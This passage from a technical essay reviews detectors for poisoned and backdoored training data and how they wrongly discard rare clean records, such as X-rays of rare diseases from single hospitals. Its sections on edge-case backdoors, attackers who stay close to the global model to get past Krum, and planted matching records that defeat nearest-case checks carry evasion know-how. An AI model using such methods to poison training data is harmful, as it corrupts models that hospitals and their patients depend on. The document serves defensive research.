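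Gao, Peng and colleagues, in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, a paper from the 2025 NDSS security conference, report that ASSET flagged 37.02 percent of a clean copy of CIFAR-10. Their own detector, Telltale, flagged 1.24 percent. They also tested Confusion Training, which adds randomly labelled clean records to training so that the model struggles to learn anything but the poison. The table shows the clean false-positive rates in their comparisons:

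| Data | ASSET | Confusion Training | Telltale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 37.02% | 6.59% | 1.24% |
| Clean-label poison (0.05% of images) | 1.46% | 8.31% | 0.61% |
| Backdoor that works on only one class of input | 37.52% | 2.35% | 0.45% |
| Poison designed to resemble clean data | 24.61% | 4.90% | 1.97% |

ASSET's first two results are striking because 0.05 percent of CIFAR-10 is only 25 images. A possible explanation is that ASSET sets its threshold in the gap between clean and poisoned records, so without a gap it divides the clean records instead. Gao and colleagues say that ASSET assumes the data is poisoned, but they were comparing it with their own work and had less reason to tune ASSET well.

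The paper's abstract overstates Telltale's result. It says the false-positive rate was at most 0.61 percent in all evaluations, but the table contains two higher rates, and a test on ImageNet gave 0.75 percent. These rates are still low.

Telltale tracks each record's loss through training. It discards the epochs before the model has settled, compresses the remaining sequence of losses, and converts it into frequencies with a Fourier transform. It then groups the records with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that can return a single cluster. When Gao and colleagues used k-means with two clusters instead, Telltale flagged 50.97 percent of the records in clean data.

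In two of the tests, the trained model also misclassified about 59 percent of the clean images that Telltale wrongly flagged. Gao and colleagues regard these misclassified images as similar to noise, but some may be rare cases that the model failed to learn. Removing those cases would do little harm to that model. However, Telltale is meant for companies that clean a dataset once and sell it to many customers, and a customer's better model might have learned them.

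### Separate thresholds for each source and class

The simplest safeguard is to compare each record only with others from the same source. Suppose the representations from the clinic with the old scanner are all about 30 degrees from those of other hospitals. The clinic's typical X-ray then has a cosine distance of 1 − cos 30° = 0.13 from the other hospitals' average, so a common threshold of 0.1 would remove nearly all the clinic's records. The detector keeps most of them if it first subtracts the clinic's usual shift or sets a threshold from the clinic's own scores.

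The TraceGuard tests support setting a separate threshold for each source, since CC3M lost 5 percent of its records when filtered alone and 41 percent when filtered as part of the mixture. But separate thresholds can also let poison through. If 30 percent of a source's records are poisoned and the detector removes only that source's top 5 percent, at least five-sixths of the poison remains. Subtracting a source's usual shift is also risky. In the main test of FedEDAuth, the chip-image defence, malicious clients scratched all their images, and this correction would have hidden much of the difference that exposed them.

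Thresholds by class have a further problem with small numbers. A hospital with five tuberculosis X-rays can't estimate the 99th percentile of their scores. The usual statistical remedy is to combine a small group's estimate with that of a larger one, for example

t = (n · t_class + k · t_source) / (n + k),

where n is the number of records in the class and k sets how many records the class needs before its own estimate dominates. With n = 5 and k = 50, the source's threshold has ten times the weight of the class's. The rare class then gets almost the same threshold as the common ones, which is what the safeguard was supposed to avoid.

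A similar idea works for whole clients. Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025), in *KeTS*, compare each client's model update with the same client's previous update, because in federated learning with very different clients, defences often mistake honest outliers for attackers. If S is the cosine similarity between the two updates and it isn't negative, the distance factor is

d = (1 − S) + ‖u_t − u_{t−1}‖,

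and a larger d lowers the client's trust score. A clinic with unusual patients can keep a high score as long as its updates remain consistent. Suppose its updates have a similarity of 0.9 and lie 0.2 apart, so that d is 0.3. An attacker whose updates have a similarity of 0.2 and lie 1.0 apart has a d of 1.8.

On handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, KeTS beat the best competing defence by more than 24 and 14 percent on average. But the attackers in these tests were only trying to make the model worse in general. Obioma and colleagues argue that a client planting a backdoor has to behave unusually consistently, and KeTS would favour such a client. KeTS could also penalise a very small clinic whose patients change from one round to the next, because it immediately sets a client's trust to zero if an update points away from the previous one, so that S is negative.

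### Looking for one similar case

A detector can also compare a record with the nearest case from another source instead of with a class average. In the earlier example, three hospitals had pneumonia averages at 10, 15 and 20 degrees. A rare but clean X-ray at 60 degrees scored 0.29 against them, and a poisoned one at 80 degrees scored 0.58. Suppose the third hospital also has an unusual case at 58 degrees. The rare X-ray is 2 degrees away from that case, so its score falls to 1 − cos 2°, or about 0.001.

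The poisoned record's score also falls, to 0.07, because it is now 22 degrees from the nearest case. The old threshold of 0.4 would let it through, so the hospital needs a much lower one, such as 0.01. The next table treats each average as one of that hospital's ordinary cases:

| Comparison | Rare record (60°) | Poisoned record (80°) |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the three averages | 0.29 | 0.58 |
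| Nearest case, with one at 58° in the third hospital | 0.0006 | 0.07 |
| Nearest case, with no similar case anywhere | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Nearest case, after an attacker plants records at 79° in the first two hospitals | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |
| Second-nearest hospital, after the same attack | 0.05 | 0.0002 |

If no other hospital has a similar case, the rare record again scores far above the threshold. The distance to the nearest case then shows only that the other hospitals have nothing relevant to compare it with. A careful detector would report this as missing evidence and send the record to a person instead of treating it as a high score. TraceGuard's support gap similarly allows for missing evidence.

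An attacker who plants matching records in two hospitals can make the poison look better supported than the rare disease. Requiring similar cases in at least two other hospitals, as in the last row of the table, doesn't solve this problem. The genuine record fails that requirement because it has only one real counterpart, and an attacker who has already planted two matches can still meet it.

Many defences need an honest majority, which may not exist among the few sources that have seen a rare case. Under the common assumption that *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) describes, up to nine of 20 clients may be malicious. If the clients are hospitals and only three report cases of a disease, two dishonest hospitals can outvote the third. *Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Deep Learning* (2024) reports a similar problem when clients are chosen at random in each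 training round. A backdoor's success rate rose abruptly in rounds where malicious clients outnumbered honest ones.

Looking for individual cases also reveals more than sharing class averages does, and patients with rare diseases are the easiest to identify.

### Agreement among several measures

A clean record may be unusual on one measure, so a detector can require several measures to agree before flagging it, as TraceGuard does with its rankings.

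Five of the six features use the same encoder, and most of those five use the same neighbours, so a photograph with an unusual caption can have low support, a large support gap and high disagreement at once. If the six features were independent, only 1.6 percent of clean records would be in the top tenth on three or more of them.

In the clean CC3M data, TraceGuard removed 43.46 percent of the records in the top tenth on at least three features, compared with 5.00 percent of all records. Agreement therefore made a false flag more likely for the most unusual clean records. The pattern reversed on the COCO validation set, where TraceGuard removed 2.82 percent of such records but 5.45 percent of those in the top tenth on no feature.

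Measures that use different evidence should be less likely to flag the same clean record by mistake. A hospital might combine a representation score with the date a record arrived, the scanner that made it and the person who entered the label. Even then, clean records from a new clinic with a new scanner and a new patient group would look unusual on every measure.

### Requiring a shared pattern

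A backdoor needs many records that contain the same association, so a detector can look for what suspicious records have in common. TraceGuard's second stage does this by selecting all records that share a suspicious phrase.

TraceGuard's second stage can protect clean records. In the test of the Concept-Guided Backdoor, the first selection contained 13.5 percent of the poison and 15.1 percent of the clean data. After the second stage, the selection contained all the poison and no clean records. For PoisonedEncoder, however, finding the rest of the poison raised the false-positive rate from 5.9 to 10.0 percent.

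Requiring suspicious records to share a pattern protects a lone rare record, since no other record shares its pattern, but it protects a small group of rare records much less. Suppose 300 of 100,000 captions mention the same rare disease, and 200 of them have high suspicion scores because their images are unusual. The disease's name is common among the suspicious records and uncommon elsewhere, just as an attacker's phrase would be. The detector could therefore select all 300 records, including the 100 that hadn't looked suspicious. A word from a minority dialect could have the same effect.

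Searching for nearest cases has the opposite weakness, because it favours small groups over lone records. Using both methods would cover more situations, but a detector would still need a rule for when they conflict. Five similar X-rays from two hospitals could show a rare disease or be the start of an attack.

### Alternatives to deletion

A defender can give a suspicious record less weight instead of deleting it. This limits the damage from each mistake but leaves some of the poison active. With a weight of 0.1, an attacker who supplies 2,500 poisoned records has roughly the influence of 250 at full weight, and 250 were enough to plant a backdoor in several experiments. A rare clean record has no similar records to make up for its lower weight, so the model may fail to memorise it. Obioma and colleagues also warn that in federated learning, small amounts of missed poison can accumulate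 over many rounds.

Relabelling keeps the record but can do more harm than deletion. The method that corrects a stop sign labelled "speed limit" could also change the label on the plate that looks like an apple. Training on the label "apple" would teach the model something false, while deleting the plate would leave it with less data on unusual plates. FedSIR changes a label only when two guesses agree, but both could be wrong for the same reason if the clean clients' data contains no such plate.

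A person can sometimes tell a rare disease from a wrong label even when no comparison with other sources would reveal the difference. Whether such review is practical depends mainly on the false-positive rate. In one of Telltale's tests, 500 of 50,000 images were poisoned, and the detector flagged 486 of them along with 113 clean ones. Reviewing all 599 at 30 seconds each would take about five hours. On a clean dataset of the same size, ASSET's false-positive rate of 37.02 percent would mean reviewing 18,510 images, which would take about 154 hours.

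Reviewers need the right expertise and an explanation of why the detector flagged a record. *RAB²-DEF* (2024) describes a defence that scores clients and provides visual explanations of why it rejected a client. The paper claims that the defence can distinguish attackers from "poor clients", whose models also perform badly because their data is skewed. A radiologist can confirm that an X-ray shows tuberculosis, but review offers much less protection against clean-label poison, whose trigger may be invisible.

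### Backdoors in naturally rare inputs

All these safeguards assume that unusual records are mostly clean. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, used unusual records to attack federated learning. The trigger in their "edge-case" backdoors is a kind of input that is already rare, so the attacker doesn't need to add a sticker or pattern. For example, they labelled pictures of Southwest Airlines planes "truck" and sevens from old Swedish church records "1". The attacks worked when only 0.5 to 1 percent of all clients were malicious.

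A simple calculation shows why rare inputs suit an attacker. Let x be the representation of the rare input as it enters one layer of a network, and x′ that of an ordinary clean record. The attacker wants a change Δ to the layer's weights that shifts the output for x by e but leaves the output for x′ alone. Then Δx = e and Δx′ = 0, so

Δ(x − x′) = e, and therefore ‖Δ‖ ≥ ‖e‖ / ‖x − x′‖.

Doubling the rare input's distance from ordinary records halves the smallest change an attacker needs to make. A smaller change is easier to hide from a server that checks the size of clients' updates. Attackers can check that their chosen inputs are rare enough by measuring density among representations, which is how some defenders look for poison.

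The same inequality suggests that clean rare records are a defence. If honest clients hold images of Southwest planes labelled "airplane", the attacker has to change the model's output for one plane without changing it for another very similar one, which requires a larger change to the model. In the experiments, the attack became weaker as honest clients received more of the rare images with correct labels, though it was still fairly strong when they held half of them.

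A defence that rejects unusual clients can therefore remove the data that would weaken the backdoor. Wang and colleagues tested Krum, which keeps only the client update closest to the others, and Multi-Krum, which keeps several. They gave images of Southwest planes to the attacker and, correctly labelled, to ten honest clients. Krum never selected an update from these eleven clients. Multi-Krum occasionally did, but only when several of the honest ones took part in the same round. Those honest clients played a role similar to the matching cases in the hospital example.

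Krum didn't reliably stop the attack either. It blocked attackers who only trained on the poisoned images, but not those who also kept their updates close to the current global model. Krum made this second kind of attack stronger, because it could discard the honest updates and keep the malicious one.

Since the poisoned samples here are also unusual, a detector needs some other evidence, and the label is the best candidate. A model that has never trained on the poison should normally recognise a Southwest plane as an airplane, even though such planes are rare. A detector could therefore use a neighbour's model in FedRN, or VDC's questions about the image, to reject the picture when it is labelled "truck" and keep it when it is labelled "airplane". This wouldn't work for an input that the reference model can't recognise, such as an X-ray of a disease that only one hospital has seen.

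### Measuring the harm to rare records

A low overall false-positive rate can hide heavy losses in a small group. If a detector removes half of a subgroup that makes up 1 percent of the clean data, and 0.5 percent of everything else, its overall rate is

0.01 × 0.50 + 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.00995,

or about 1 percent. Telltale's results on unbalanced data leave this possibility open. On a set of about 5,500 questions sorted into six classes, its false-positive rate was 0.38 percent, or about 21 questions. The smallest class had 86 questions. If all 21 came from that class, it would have lost a quarter of its records.

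Anyone testing a detector should report its false-positive rate for each source, class and known subgroup, as Li and colleagues did for sources. Rates for small groups also need a margin of error. If a detector flags none of 30 clean records from a clinic, its true false-positive rate there could still be nearly 10 percent. At a rate of 10 percent, the chance of no false flags would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. A hospital can't report a rate for a subgroup that its records don't identify, such as speakers of a dialect.

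The next measurement is how well the trained model handles rare cases after filtering. Overall accuracy is a weak measure of this. When Li and colleagues removed clean records at random, accuracy rose from 90.17 to 93.00 percent in one test and from 83.00 to 84.73 percent in another, though each condition had only one training run. A separate test set of rare cases is more informative if it contains enough of them.

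Wang and colleagues compare a model's accuracy across clients by dividing the lowest accuracy on any client's data by the highest. If a model is 90 percent accurate for one hospital and 45 percent for another, the ratio is 0.5. They tested this with 90 clients whose data had the same distribution, except that one honest client also had 588 correctly labelled pictures of WOW Airlines planes. The defense Krum kept out the attacker but also rejected the honest client, and the ratio was low because the model couldn't classify those planes. Without Krum, the ratio improved, but the attacker was able to backdoor the model.

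Real clients have different data, so the ratio will usually be below 1 even without a defence, and the filter should be judged by how much it lowers the ratio. The ratio can also mislead, since a model that is equally bad for every client scores 1, and a client's average can hide poor results for a few of its patients.

Finally, a detector should be tested on data with no poison, because most datasets it examines will probably be clean. The test should measure the whole procedure, including the threshold, because a detector that always removes the top 5 percent will discard clean records however well it ranks them. It should also use the same mixture of sources as the real data. A test on CC3M alone would have predicted a false-positive rate of 5 percent for the web images, but the detector removed 41 percent of them in the mixture.
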